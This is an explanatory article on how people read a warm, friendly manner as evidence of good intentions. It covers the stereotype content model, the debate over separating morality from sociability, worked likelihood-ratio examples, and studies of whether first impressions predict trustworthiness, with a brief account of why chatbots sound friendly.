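# Warmth as a sign of good intentions, in people and in chatbots

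## What is warmth, and why do people read it as a sign of intent?

In social psychology, warmth is how friendly, kind and well-meaning a person seems to others. People form this impression soon after meeting a stranger and use it to guess the stranger's intentions. Psychologists have studied this habit in experiments since the 1940s. It now also matters for chatbots, which many people talk to every day and which often use a friendly tone.

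A traveller is dragging a heavy suitcase towards a flight of station stairs when a stranger smiles, says good morning and offers to carry it up. The traveller has a second or two to judge whether the stranger means well or will walk off with the case, and whether he can carry it or will drop it halfway. The traveller needs both answers, because the stranger's intentions matter little if he is too weak to lift the case. The smile and the greeting bear only on whether he means well.

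### The stereotype content model

The psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick built a theory of social judgment around perceived intent, which they call "warmth", and perceived ability, which they call "competence". *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) counts sincerity, kindness and trustworthiness among the traits of warmth, and skill, confidence and intelligence among those of competence.

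Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues named the theory the stereotype content model and first applied it to social groups. Earlier psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as a general dislike of outsiders. For *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske and her colleagues asked nine samples of people to rate groups that differed in gender, ethnicity, race, class, age or disability. They wanted to measure the stereotypes a society shares more than each rater's private opinion. Many of the stereotypes were mixed, good on one dimension and bad on the other. Crossing the two dimensions gives four combinations, and each goes with its own emotion and kind of treatment.

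| Warmth | Competence | Emotion | Groups that US respondents placed here | Treatment that goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Admiration, pride | Middle-class people, US citizens | Help and company |
| High | Low | Pity | Older people, disabled people | Help, but also neglect |
| Low | High | Envy | Rich people, female professionals | Company, but also attack |
| Low | Low | Contempt, disgust | Homeless people, drug addicts | Attack and neglect |

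Perceived warmth is linked to whether people actively help or attack a group, and perceived competence to whether they more passively associate with it or ignore it. *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, a 2007 review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, gives the example of shopkeepers from an envied minority, whose neighbours buy from them in ordinary times but may loot their shops when order breaks down. By then the researchers had found the pattern in 19 nations on four continents, except that people in the Asian samples rated their own society's reference groups as neutral on both dimensions. The researchers attributed this to norms of modesty.

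According to the model, these ratings come from social structure. People see a group as competent when it has high status, and as cold when it competes with their own. In the 2007 review, the correlation between status and competence averages 0.94 across groups, where 1 would be a perfect match. The status questions ask about prestigious jobs and economic success, which a person can get through inheritance or luck, so respondents seem to assume that high-status people have earned their position. Groups seen as more competitive are rated as less warm, as the theory predicts, but this correlation is much weaker, at −0.52 across groups and −0.27 across individual raters.

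The same thing seems to happen between two people. Fiske and colleagues cite experiments, unpublished at the time, in which researchers arbitrarily assigned participants to compete or cooperate. The competitors came to dislike each other and the cooperators came to like each other, though their characters had not changed. So how warm someone seems depends partly on the situation. The man on the station stairs can seem warm more easily than a rival for the last seat on the train, whatever either of them is like.

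This model defines warmth as perceived intent, so rating someone as warm is nearly the same as rating them as well-meaning, and it is unsurprising that the two ratings agree. The narrower claim that a warm manner (a smile, a greeting, friendly wording) leads people to infer good intentions does need evidence. Much of the research uses trait words such as "friendly" and "sincere" side by side and doesn't separate manner from character, though a separate literature covers that distinction.

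### Does warmth come first?

Fiske, Cuddy and Glick also claim that people judge warmth before competence and give it more weight, an idea known as the primacy of warmth. Their reason is evolutionary. When an animal meets a stranger, whether the stranger intends harm matters more than how capable he is of it. This is plausible, but it is an argument that putting warmth first would have been useful, and experiments are needed to show that people do so.

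Solomon Asch published the most famous of these in 1946. He gave undergraduates a list of traits describing one person: intelligent, skilful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious. A second group received the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". The students wrote a sketch of the person, then chose the better fit from each of several pairs of opposite traits, and finally ranked the listed words by how much each had shaped their impression. Changing that one word changed the students' overall impression. According to the summary by Fiske and her co-authors, an intelligent person seemed wise if warm and sly if cold.

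Textbooks have presented this for decades as proof that warmth comes first. Nauts, Langer, Huijsmans and colleagues re-examined the original data in *Forming Impressions of Personality* (2014), a replication that reuses Asch's title, and found that he had not shown this. Only 6 of his 42 students ranked "warm" as the most important of the seven words on the list, which is exactly the number expected by chance. Asch had never claimed that warmth comes first. His theory was that people form an impression as a whole, so the weight of any trait depends on the other traits. In another of his studies, he put "warm" among words like "obedient", "weak", "shallow" and "vain", and it hardly mattered.

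Nauts and colleagues then repeated the experiment online, with 1,023 participants divided among seven lists. Among those who saw the classic warm list, 19.5% ranked "warm" first and 55.3% ranked "intelligent" first. The gap was smaller on the cold list, where 30.0% ranked "cold" first and 36.2% ranked "intelligent" first, though another 29.2% ranked "cold" last. Similarly, in their written sketches, participants mentioned intelligence about as often as warmth, and in a coded sample, 54% of the sketches from the warm list didn't mention warmth or coldness at all.

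Even so, warmth did affect people's impressions. The replication team also scored each sketch by subtracting its negative words from its positive ones. The average was 3.24 for the warm person and 1.77 for the cold one, whereas replacing "polite" with "blunt" made no difference. The rankings may also mislead, as Nauts and her co-authors concede, because people may not know which words influenced them. Asch's lists also contain far more words about ability than about warmth, so they are poorly suited to comparing the two. His experiment supports the view that warmth matters a good deal, but not the view that it matters most.

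In the replication, participants interpreted "warm" differently depending on the other adjectives in the list. In some conditions they took it to mean that the person was truly kind-hearted, and in others they took it as the tool of a cold-hearted manipulator. So people don't always treat warmth as a sign of good intent, even when they have only a handful of adjectives to go on.

Bogdan Wojciszke's trait studies, summarised in the 2007 review, offer better support for primacy. In one, warmth and competence together accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour, so someone who knew only an action's scores on those two dimensions could predict most of the differences between ratings. In another, people recalled more than a thousand events from their own lives and framed three-quarters of them in terms of either morality or competence. A further study scored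 200 trait words on a dozen dimensions. Only warmth and competence predicted how favourable a word was overall, and together they accounted for 97% of the variance.

These high percentages show that the two dimensions matter jointly, but not which matters more. The relevant figures for that are the separate weights in the last study, 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence, which put warmth moderately ahead. However, Wojciszke called the first dimension "morality" and described it with words including fair, honest and righteous. Fiske and her co-authors count these traits as warmth, which is reasonable given their definition, but a finding about honesty may not apply to smiling.

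There are two kinds of evidence about how quickly people process warmth. In lexical decision tasks, where participants indicate as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word, they recognise warmth words faster than competence words of the same length. When people see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgments of trustworthiness match the ones they make without a time limit most closely, followed by their judgments of competence. This shows that the judgments are consistent, but not that they are accurate or that people judge trustworthiness first.

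Later work has made the claim of primacy more precise, and weaker. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues wrote *Navigating the Social World* (2021) as an "adversarial collaboration", in which proponents of five competing models of social judgment, including Fiske, worked together on the paper to settle what they could. They noticed that "priority" had different meanings in different models.

- Processing speed. People recognise and classify information about warmth faster.
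- Subjective weight. When people form an impression of someone they expect to deal with, they look for information about warmth first, spend longer on it and let it count for more.
- Pragmatic diagnosticity, or how visible, stable and agreed-upon a quality is. Here competence wins, because titles, test results and wealth are there for everyone to see, while people disagree about who is nice.

The collaborators also state that work on the stereotype content model had never tested its premise that people look for warmth first. The support for that premise came from other laboratories. When researchers in the Fiske group let people describe social groups in their own words, people's remarks about ability tended to come earlier, and remarks about sociability caught up later. The evidence for putting warmth first is strongest when someone is about to deal directly with a single unfamiliar person,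 as the traveller is with the man on the stairs. It is much weaker for someone sorting forty social groups on a questionnaire.

### What else makes someone seem warm

The weak correlation between competition and warmth bothered even the model's supporters. Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt report in *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception* (2015) that the correlation averaged only −0.32 in earlier work, and that it reached or approached statistical significance in just 18 of 36 samples from 25 nations. They suspected that the standard questions were too narrow because they covered only whether a group takes power or resources from others. A group can also pose a symbolic threat, which means that people believe its values clash with their own.

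To test this, Kervyn and colleagues had 105 American adults rate 20 groups, with each person rating five. Competition over resources alone explained 35% of the variance in how sociable the groups seemed. Adding symbolic threat raised the figure to 60%, and competition was then no longer a significant independent predictor at the group level. In a second study, with 85 participants and 16 groups, a new pair of questions, one about resources and one about values, predicted warmth clearly better than the old questions. They conclude that a group may cooperate well in economic life and still seem cold to people who think it holds the wrong values.

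This result may not hold everywhere. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* reports that perceived threat to property was associated with lower warmth, while cultural threat added nothing to the prediction. The groups and questions differed from the American ones, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but the relative importance of values and resources probably varies from place to place. By the time of the 2021 collaboration, proponents of the stereotype content model had adopted the amendment, and they now describe competition as being over both resources and values.

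In 2016, Alex Koch and colleagues proposed a rival account, the agency-beliefs-communion model. They objected that if researchers give people scales for warmth and competence, those are the dimensions they will find. Koch's team instead asked people how similar various groups were to one another, without saying in what respect, and then worked out which dimensions best explained the answers. The two that stood out were agency, which here means status and socioeconomic success, and beliefs, from conservative to progressive. People agreed fairly well about which groups were successful and which were progressive, but disagreed about which were high in communion, the team's term for roughly what others call warmth.

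Raters disagreed about which groups were warm. Progressives found progressive groups warmer, conservatives found conservative groups warmer, and people who saw themselves as high in agency found high-agency groups warmer. On this view, people infer a group's warmth from how much it resembles them. In experiments that Abele and colleagues describe, participants also transferred more money to members of groups they considered similar to themselves.

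The two models have been only partly reconciled. The 2021 paper proposes neutral names, "vertical" for getting ahead (competence, agency, status) and "horizontal" for getting along (warmth, communion, morality). Supporters of four of the five models accepted these as the two basic dimensions, but Koch's side still wanted beliefs included as a third. Part of the dispute may come from differences in method. Koch's studies typically use 40 groups or more, while work on the stereotype content model uses 12 to 20 and the rest use just a few. Someone comparing dozens of groups is surveying a society from a distance and has no reason to imagine meeting any of them. The collaborators left the question open pending experiments they proposed, which would vary the number of groups and the rater's purpose.

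Koch's and Kervyn's findings raise the same problem for reading warmth as a sign of intent. If people see warmth in whoever shares their values, an impression of warmth depends on the perceiver as well as the person perceived. The traveller may find the stranger warm because the stranger is kind, or because he dresses and talks like the people at home.

### How much a friendly manner should count

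Whether the traveller would be right to trust the smile is a separate question, which depends on how smiles and intentions are related. Three terms are useful here. A *cue* is something a person can observe and uses to judge something they can't, as the traveller uses the smile to judge the intention behind it. A *heuristic* is a simple rule used in place of a fuller weighing of the evidence. The *warmth heuristic* is the rule of taking a warm manner as evidence of good intentions.

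How good the rule is depends on the cue's *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the cue appears in well-meaning people than in ill-meaning ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of well-meaning strangers and 40% of ill-meaning ones act warmly. The ratio is then 80/40, or 2. Suppose also that 70% of the strangers who approach travellers at this station mean well. This is the *prior*, the probability that a stranger means well before the traveller has seen any cue.

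Now picture 1,000 such strangers. Of the 700 who mean well, 560 act warmly. Of the 300 who mean ill, 120 do. That makes 680 warm strangers in all, and 560 of them mean well, or about 82%. The smile has raised the probability of good intentions from 70% to 82%. The same result comes more quickly from odds, the number of well-meaning strangers for each ill-meaning one:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

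Here the odds before are 7 to 3, and multiplying by 2 gives 14 to 3, which is again about 82%.

If ill-meaning strangers acted warmly as often as well-meaning ones, 80% of the time, the ratio would be 1. The traveller would learn nothing from the smile, and the probability would stay at 70%. The prior matters as much as the ratio. In a place where only 20% of the strangers who approach mean well, a smile with the same ratio of 2 raises the probability to only 33%, and handing over the suitcase would be a bad idea.

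A cold manner is also informative, and in this example it changes the estimate more than a warm one does. Only 20% of the well-meaning strangers act coldly, against 60% of the ill-meaning ones, so a cold manner has a ratio of one third. It lowers the probability of good intentions from 70% to about 44%, a drop of 26 points, whereas a warm manner raised it by 12. The more common of two possible manners always moves the estimate less, and at this station 680 of the 1,000 strangers act warmly and only 320 coldly.

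According to Fiske and colleagues, people discount warm behaviour because they know anyone can be pleasant when the occasion calls for it. A single mean act can undo an impression of warmth, since no social pressure explains it. In their account, people judge competence differently, treating one brilliant performance as proof of ability even if a few blunders follow.

Studies disagree on whether people judge this way. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) showed participants the behaviour of several people one item at a time and had them update their ratings as they went, which is closer to getting to know someone than reading a list of adjectives. In three studies, they did not find that participants gave extra weight to cold behaviour or to competent behaviour. *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences*,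 a study of Chinese undergraduates, found stronger inferences from negative behaviour than from positive, but only for warmth. It measured the conclusions about character that people draw without being asked, so the asymmetry may belong to first reactions and fade once people deliberate, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this guess.

The traveller on the station staircase uses a rough heuristic rather than multiplying odds. They trust the stranger more if the stranger is warm, and this is right as long as the ratio is above 1. But they can't tell the ratio from a single encounter, because a smile with a ratio of 2 looks the same as a smile with a ratio of 1, and a person who learned the heuristic among one kind of stranger will keep applying it among other kinds, where the ratio may be different.

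### What a chatbot is

A chatbot is very different from a human stranger. It is built on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. At this stage, the model continues a news report or a recipe as readily as a dialogue, in whatever tone the preceding text suggests. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, including conversations in which one party answers questions helpfully and politely. They usually also train it towards replies that human raters prefer. The program then answers in the manner of those examples. It produces a friendly greeting or an offer of help in the same way as the rest of its reply, as a likely continuation given its training. Developers can make the same model chattier or more curt by changing the examples.

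## Is being friendly the same as being good?

In the stereotype content model, friendliness and honesty are parts of one quality, warmth. Yet a person can easily have one without the other, as when a good storyteller cheats on his taxes or an honest accountant is dull and curt. Critics of the model argue that warmth combines two separate qualities, *sociability* (being friendly, outgoing and easy to be with) and *morality* (being honest, fair and trustworthy). If they are right, a friendly manner is weaker evidence of good intentions than the word "warmth" suggests.

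The mixture also makes studies hard to compare. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter by researchers on the critics' side, points out that psychologists have measured "warmth" with very different questions. The 2002 study of stereotypes measured how warm, good-natured, tolerant and sincere groups seemed, and the last two words have a good deal to do with morality. A 2007 study by Cuddy and colleagues also reported results about warmth, but it used only "warm" and "friendly" and didn't measure anything like honesty.

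### Early evidence for a split

Leach, Ellemers and Barreto drew the distinction in *Group virtue* (2007), a paper on how people see their own groups. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together and so probably reflect the same underlying judgment. Positive traits formed three clusters: morality, sociability and competence. Participants said that their group's morality mattered more to them than its sociability or competence. People may say this because it sounds good, so the researchers also used what Leach (2014), in *Are we good (enough)?*, calls more subtle methods. In one of these, they worked out which cluster best explained how positively people evaluated their group, and it was again morality.

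In 2011, Marco Brambilla and his colleagues tested whether this also holds for strangers, since people have a special stake in thinking their own group honest. They had participants choose the traits that would help them decide whether someone deserved their good opinion. Participants chose more morality traits than sociability or competence traits, whether the person belonged to their own group or to another.

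In *You want to give a good impression?* (2012), Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues invented an ethnic group, the Ortandesi, and told 105 Italian students that its members would soon be immigrating to Italy. They told each student that the group was either high or low in only one kind of trait. The students then rated their overall impression of the group from 1 to 7.

| What the students learned about | Impression if high | Impression if low | Gap |
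|---|---|---|---|
| Morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) | 5.58 | 1.94 | 3.64 |
| Sociability (friendly, warm, likeable) | 4.88 | 3.56 | 1.32 |
| Competence (intelligent, competent, skilful) | 4.73 | 3.30 | 1.43 |

Morality made by far the largest difference, mostly because low morality had such a strong negative effect. Other students had rated the three sets of words as about equally favourable, so the moral words weren't simply nicer. A second study, in which 112 students learned about all three qualities at once, gave the same ranking. In a third, moral traits affected how much students liked a group by changing how dangerous it seemed. A story about mass immigration probably makes people think of threats more than a story about a new neighbour would.

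Brambilla and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary argument for putting warmth first is really about morality, because a stranger's honesty is a better clue to whether they mean harm than their likeability is.

### How much more morality counts

In all of these studies the researchers had decided for themselves which traits were moral and which were sociable. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, began by asking. Groups of participants rated 170 traits for how useful each would be in judging a person's moral character, warmth or abilities, on a scale from 1 to 9. (Goodwin and his co-authors use "warmth" in a narrow sense, close to sociability.) These are the average ratings for the traits they then chose for one of their main studies:

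| Kind of trait | Examples | Useful for judging morality | Useful for judging warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly moral | Honest, fair, loyal, courageous | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Mainly sociable | Sociable, playful, funny, easygoing | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Both | Kind, humble, helpful, forgiving | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Ability | Intelligent, musical, organised, athletic | 3.94 | 3.84 |

Kindness is clearly both a sociable trait and a moral one, which may be why people so easily confuse sociability with morality. Participants also thought sociable traits were more useful than ability traits for judging someone's morality, so they saw some connection between the two.

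The researchers next had participants rate US presidents and people from their own lives on these traits, and give an overall impression of each person. People who seem honest often seem friendly too, so many of the traits overlap as predictors. After the researchers removed this overlap, the mainly moral traits explained on average almost eight times as much of the variance in overall impressions as the mainly sociable ones. They even explained more than the traits that are both moral and sociable, such as kindness.

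That ratio may be too high. The same participant rated both the traits and the overall impression, and someone who can't stand a former colleague may call him dishonest for that reason. Two other designs avoid this problem. In the first, an experiment run twice, the researchers wrote the descriptions and varied morality and sociability independently. Participants judged people in 12 social roles, including surgeon, judge, close friend, boss, daughter's fiancé and shop cashier. Morality had the stronger effect in 75% of the roles, and the two were equal in the rest. Morality's advantage was larger in roles that participants considered more important. No participant saw different kinds of trait side by side, so they couldn't simply have been reporting a belief that character should matter more.

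For the second estimate, the researchers used 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. Raters who didn't know the hypothesis scored the information in each obituary about the person's character, sociability and competence, and other adults read the obituary and gave their impression of the person. Information about character explained a little over two and a half times as much of the variance in these impressions as information about sociability did. This is probably the better of the two estimates, since different people did the scoring and the judging. Sociability still contributed independently, so it was not only a stand-in for morality.

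### When friendliness counts against someone

These results show that morality weighs more than friendliness, but that could be true even if both were parts of a single quality. *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart* (Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, 2016) tested whether they are. The researchers asked 507 people to each rate six people they knew on 18 traits. The six were someone they liked, someone they disliked, someone they respected, someone they didn't respect, a parent and a teacher. Another 414 people rated only the first four, using a list that included some traits that belong to two categories at once.

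A factor analysis for each of these ten targets gave three clusters: morality, sociability and competence. Three clusters fitted the data clearly better than two, though the fit was only borderline by the usual statistical standards, and a fourth added almost nothing. In the first sample, morality correlated on average at 0.30 with sociability and 0.53 with competence. When the researchers forced the data into two clusters, morality tended to join competence, although under the standard model it should have joined sociability.

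Landy and his co-authors explain this by what an observer can learn from each quality. Morality indicates what a person is likely to aim at, and competence indicates whether they can achieve it by their own efforts. Sociability, on this account, indicates whether they can get other people to help, since an outgoing, likeable person recruits allies more easily, whatever their aims. Sociability would then be a kind of social competence. If so, people should welcome morality in anyone, but welcome friendliness much less in those with bad aims than in those with good ones.

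The experiments support the weaker part of this prediction better than the stronger part, because friendliness improved impressions of immoral people less than impressions of moral people, but still improved them. In one experiment, 99 students gave their impressions of people described by two adjectives, such as "honest" and "friendly". Friendliness improved the impression of a moral person by 1.97 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread) and that of an immoral person by 1.12. In another, 640 people read short stories about someone pursuing a good or a bad goal, and the improvements were 1.03 for the good goal and 0.40 for the bad one.

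Friendliness counted against immoral people when the questions made participants think about how the traits combine. In one experiment, 113 students generally said they would prefer an immoral person to be unsociable rather than sociable, and incompetent rather than competent. In another, 225 people read about a man called Mike and said how their impression would change if they learned that he was friendly, sociable or extroverted. It would improve if Mike was moral, improve a little if he was slightly immoral, and get worse if he was very immoral. Oddly, participants said that learning the very immoral Mike was *un*friendly would also make their impression worse, which the researchers don't explain. In a final experiment with 250 people, learning that an immoral person was sociable made no difference to participants' impression of them, but learning that a dishonest man was compassionate,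 or that a callous man was honest, improved it.

The part about allies has the least support. In the experiment with the stories, participants thought sociable characters were more likely to succeed, as the account predicts, but the researchers didn't ask whether this was because participants expected those characters to find allies. Expecting characters with bad goals to succeed also slightly improved participants' impressions of them, though on the strictest reading of the account it should have worsened them. Sociability improved impressions somewhat apart from its effect on expected success, perhaps because people just like friendly company.

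### Do people always want others to be moral?

In 2018 David Melnikoff and April Bailey disputed the other half of the account, the claim that people welcome morality in anyone. They argued that people like moral traits only when those traits suit their current goals. *Moral Character* describes the four studies they used to support this.

- Participants playing a prosecutor liked a merciless juror better than a merciful one.
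- In an imagined game of espionage, participants choosing a spy for their own side preferred a dishonest one. They generally agreed that the honest spy was the more moral person.
- Men in a committed relationship liked a faithful woman better than an unfaithful one, but this preference was weaker among men who were not in one.
- Participants divided a sum of money between themselves and someone else, knowing that a third person might reward or punish them for it. Those who had been selfish preferred a third person who didn't care about fairness, and those who had been fair preferred one who did.

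Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, in *Reply to Melnikoff and Bailey* (2018), object that mercy is closer to warmth than to morality, and that a dishonest spy is better at the job. They mainly argue that wanting someone for a task differs from thinking well of them. When Melnikoff and Bailey asked participants whom they would rather have as a friend, participants chose the merciful juror and the honest spy. Even the prosecutors did, by a smaller margin. This is a good point, but it doesn't fully answer the challenge, because people also have goals in friendship, and an honest friend helps meet those goals.

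The critics accept the study about dividing money and now claim only that people who see their own aims as moral, as most people do, value morality in others whatever their other traits. Melnikoff and Bailey's *Reply to Landy et al* (2018) continued the exchange. The dispute matters less than it may seem to for the question of reading intentions, because it concerns what people want in others. The participants who wanted a dishonest spy could still tell which of the two was more honest.

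Piazza and colleagues found that calling a Nazi "dedicated" makes him seem worse, but they argued that kindness is good in anybody. Royzman and Hagan replied that people take "kind" to mean kind to everyone, including the Nazi's victims. When they specified that the Nazi was kind to other Nazis, his kindness made him seem worse too. *Moral Character* answers that kindness can extend to everyone but dedication can't, since nobody can be equally dedicated to opposing causes. Even so, someone who receives a kindness has to guess how the same person treats others.

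### One dimension or two?

Defenders of the standard model accept that sociability and morality differ but keep both under warmth. They argue that both are prosocial, meaning they concern how a person gets on with others and treats them. Brambilla and colleagues share this view, although their experiments did much to separate the two. Kervyn and colleagues measured sociability and morality separately in their work on threat but treated both as components of warmth. Abele and colleagues negotiated a joint framework in which friendliness and morality are facets of the "horizontal" dimension of getting along. Koch, Smith and colleagues (including Fiske, Abele, Ellemers and Yzerbyt) tested a short questionnaire built on these facets in five studies with 7,972 participants and consider it validated.

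Algebra and geometry are different skills, but pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other, so it makes sense to give a single mark for mathematics. It would make less sense if algebra marks were more closely correlated with history marks. Landy's results look similar to this, because morality was more closely correlated with competence than with sociability. However, his list of moral traits included "responsible", which also describes someone who is good at a job, and this may have strengthened the correlation between morality and competence. His participants were also rating individuals they knew, while much of the evidence for the standard model comes from stereotypes of groups. It remains unclear whether to treat friendliness and morality as one dimension or two, and the answer may depend on whom people are judging. Both sides agree that researchers should ask about them separately.

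### What a friendly manner is evidence of

Smiling and greeting someone pleasantly are sociable behaviours, so they are direct evidence that a person is sociable. They are evidence that the person is moral only to the extent that sociable people tend to be moral.

If sociability and morality both follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.30 means that about 60% of the people in the more sociable half of a population are also in the more moral half, compared with 50% by chance. Being in the more sociable half then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 (60 divided by 40). The traveller at the station, who began by thinking that 70% of strangers meant well, would raise that figure to about 78% for a stranger in the more sociable half. With the correlation of 0.53 for competence, 68% of the more competent half are also in the more moral half, so on these ratings competence would be the better guide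 to morality.

These figures come from people's opinions of their acquaintances. A person who likes someone may rate them highly on everything, which would make the qualities look more closely linked than they are. The raters also knew the people they were rating, while the traveller has seen only one smile, which is weak evidence even of how sociable the stranger usually is.

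## How well do first impressions predict who can be trusted?

People's ratings of their acquaintances can't show how often first impressions of strangers are right. Researchers test this by recording a first impression and comparing it with what the stranger then does, usually in a game played for money. A judgment can be wrong even if people make it quickly and agree on it. For example, a whole jury can decide within a second that an innocent defendant looks guilty.

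### How fast people judge, and how much they agree

People judge a face's trustworthiness after a tenth of a second much as they do without a time limit. Willis and Todorov reported this in *First impressions* (2006) and found the same for attractiveness, likeability, competence and aggressiveness. Longer looks didn't bring judgments of any of the five traits significantly closer to the untimed ones. Willis and Todorov didn't test whether the judgments were right.

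Pandeirada, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can I Trust This Person?* that raters also tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy. Some of this agreement comes from averaging. If thirty people rate a face, their individual differences largely cancel out, so their average will be close to that of another thirty people even when any two raters disagree a good deal. In *Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?*, Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues criticize the standard models of facial impressions for using averaged ratings when individual observers differ substantially.

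People could also agree on who looks trustworthy for reasons unrelated to character. PsyPost's *Machine learning study identifies facial features that are central to first impressions* describes work by Jaeger and Jones, who measured how much people's features resemble emotional expressions such as a smile or a frown. This resemblance explained 53% of the variance in how trustworthy the faces seemed to American raters. So a man whose mouth naturally turns up at the corners may seem well-meaning even when he isn't smiling. Cook, Eggleston and Over, in *The cultural learning account of first impressions*, argue that people learn many of their associations between faces and character from cultural messages. People who grew up with the same picture books would then agree about what a villain looks like, even if the books were wrong.

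### Are judgments of faces right?

Many of the tests use a *trust game*. One player decides whether to send money to another, the experimenter multiplies any money sent, and the second player decides how much to give back. A second player who gives back a fair amount counts as trustworthy.

*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier results, which conflict. In 2013, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys showed participants photographs of players who had either returned money or kept it. Participants were more likely to send money to those who had returned it. Several later studies had similar results, with accuracy estimated at about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. But Rule and colleagues, also in 2013, asked for explicit ratings of trustworthiness and found no sign that the ratings were accurate.

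Even if the 55% figure is right, a trustworthy face is a weak cue. Suppose that participants judge 55% of the trustworthy people in the photographs correctly, and 55% of the untrustworthy ones. They then trust 55% of the trustworthy people and 45% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 55/45, or about 1.2. The traveller, who thought that 70% of the strangers at the station meant well, could raise that estimate to 74% for a stranger with a trustworthy face.

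The 55% may also be too high. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, many of the positive studies used the same set of photographs, and some selected the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately, so these studies don't count as independent confirmation. The details also varied between studies. One team found accuracy only for men's faces, and only when the hair was visible, while Bonnefon's team found more accuracy for women's faces, and only when they had cropped the hair out. If people could read trustworthiness from a face, one would expect more consistent results.

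Jaeger's team therefore took new photographs of 31 students at the University of Zurich who had played the trust game for real money. Another 131 students then decided, for each photograph, whether to send that person 10 Swiss francs, which the experimenters would triple. The 56 students who saw the original faces sent money more often to people whose faces they rated as trustworthy. The other 75 saw altered versions, and they were more willing to send money when software had made the same person look more trustworthy.

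Relying on looks didn't help them, as students who saw the original faces were no more likely to send money to people who gave a lot back than to people who gave little. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect, such as a rise in trust from 50% to 54% for a clearly more generous player. Over the 31 rounds, these students earned an average of 257 francs. A player choosing at random would have earned 260, and one who never sent anything would have earned 310, because the people in the photographs returned less than 7 francs on average. Knowing the base rate (how trustworthy people in this group were in general) would have helped the students much more than seeing individual faces.

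People might send money for reasons other than trust, for instance because it seems rude not to. In a second study, the researchers paid 266 students only to predict how much each person had returned. Their predictions were no better than chance, whether or not the pictures showed hair. In one analysis from the first study, the people whom students rated as more trustworthy had returned more money, but the link was tiny and disappeared in the second study. The main weakness is that both studies used the same 31 faces, all from one university. Adding judges makes the estimate for those faces more precise but doesn't make the sample of faces any larger.

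According to Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?*, Wilson and Eckel paid people for correct guesses about players from earlier trust games. The guesses had little accuracy, and gender, skin colour and attractiveness influenced them. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, reports two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of existing studies. One tested whether people who look more trustworthy are more trustworthy, and the other tested whether people judging faces do better than chance. Sutherland and Young (2022) cite this work to support their view that judgments of character from faces have "at best only limited accuracy". Over and Cook are more sceptical and call such impressions rarely accurate, though they note that the impressions can influence hiring, criminal sentencing and elections. The two positions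 are fairly close, and differ over whether a face carries a little information or none.

How well first impressions predict trustworthiness may also depend on how researchers test them. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men looked at photographs of two women and picked the more faithful one. They did better than chance when judging from the women's faces, though the number of pairs was small. When men rated women one at a time, their ratings were not accurate. Comparing two people is easier, but a traveller judging a single stranger can't make that comparison.

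### Predicting what someone will do after talking to them

A photograph leaves out most of what makes someone seem warm. Jaeger's team told the people they photographed to keep a neutral expression, so their results apply to the shape of a face, and we can learn little from them about smiles or friendly greetings. Studies of behaviour come closer to the traveller's situation.

Psychologists call a short sample of someone's behaviour a *thin slice*. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) cite Ambady and Rosenthal's well-known 1992 meta-analysis of predictions from thin slices among the evidence that quick impressions can have some predictive value. However, they argue that researchers have usually counted an impression as accurate if it matched other people's impressions or the person's self-description, and have seldom checked it against later behaviour. For example,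 if watching a teacher for half a minute predicts students' ratings of that teacher, it may only predict another impression. They add that the people observed, unlike a thief who offers to carry a suitcase, often had little reason to deceive anyone.

An experiment that Frank, Gilovich and Regan published in 1993 avoids both problems. It used the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect (act selfishly). Two cooperators earned $2 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector playing against a cooperator took $3 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did. The researchers put 99 people into groups of three strangers and let them talk for half an hour before the game. The players knew the game would follow, so anyone who planned to defect had a good reason to seem cooperative.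 Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies and reanalysed data from an earlier replication by Brosig. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that players predict cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. An odds ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance.

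| Study | Players | Talk before the game | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

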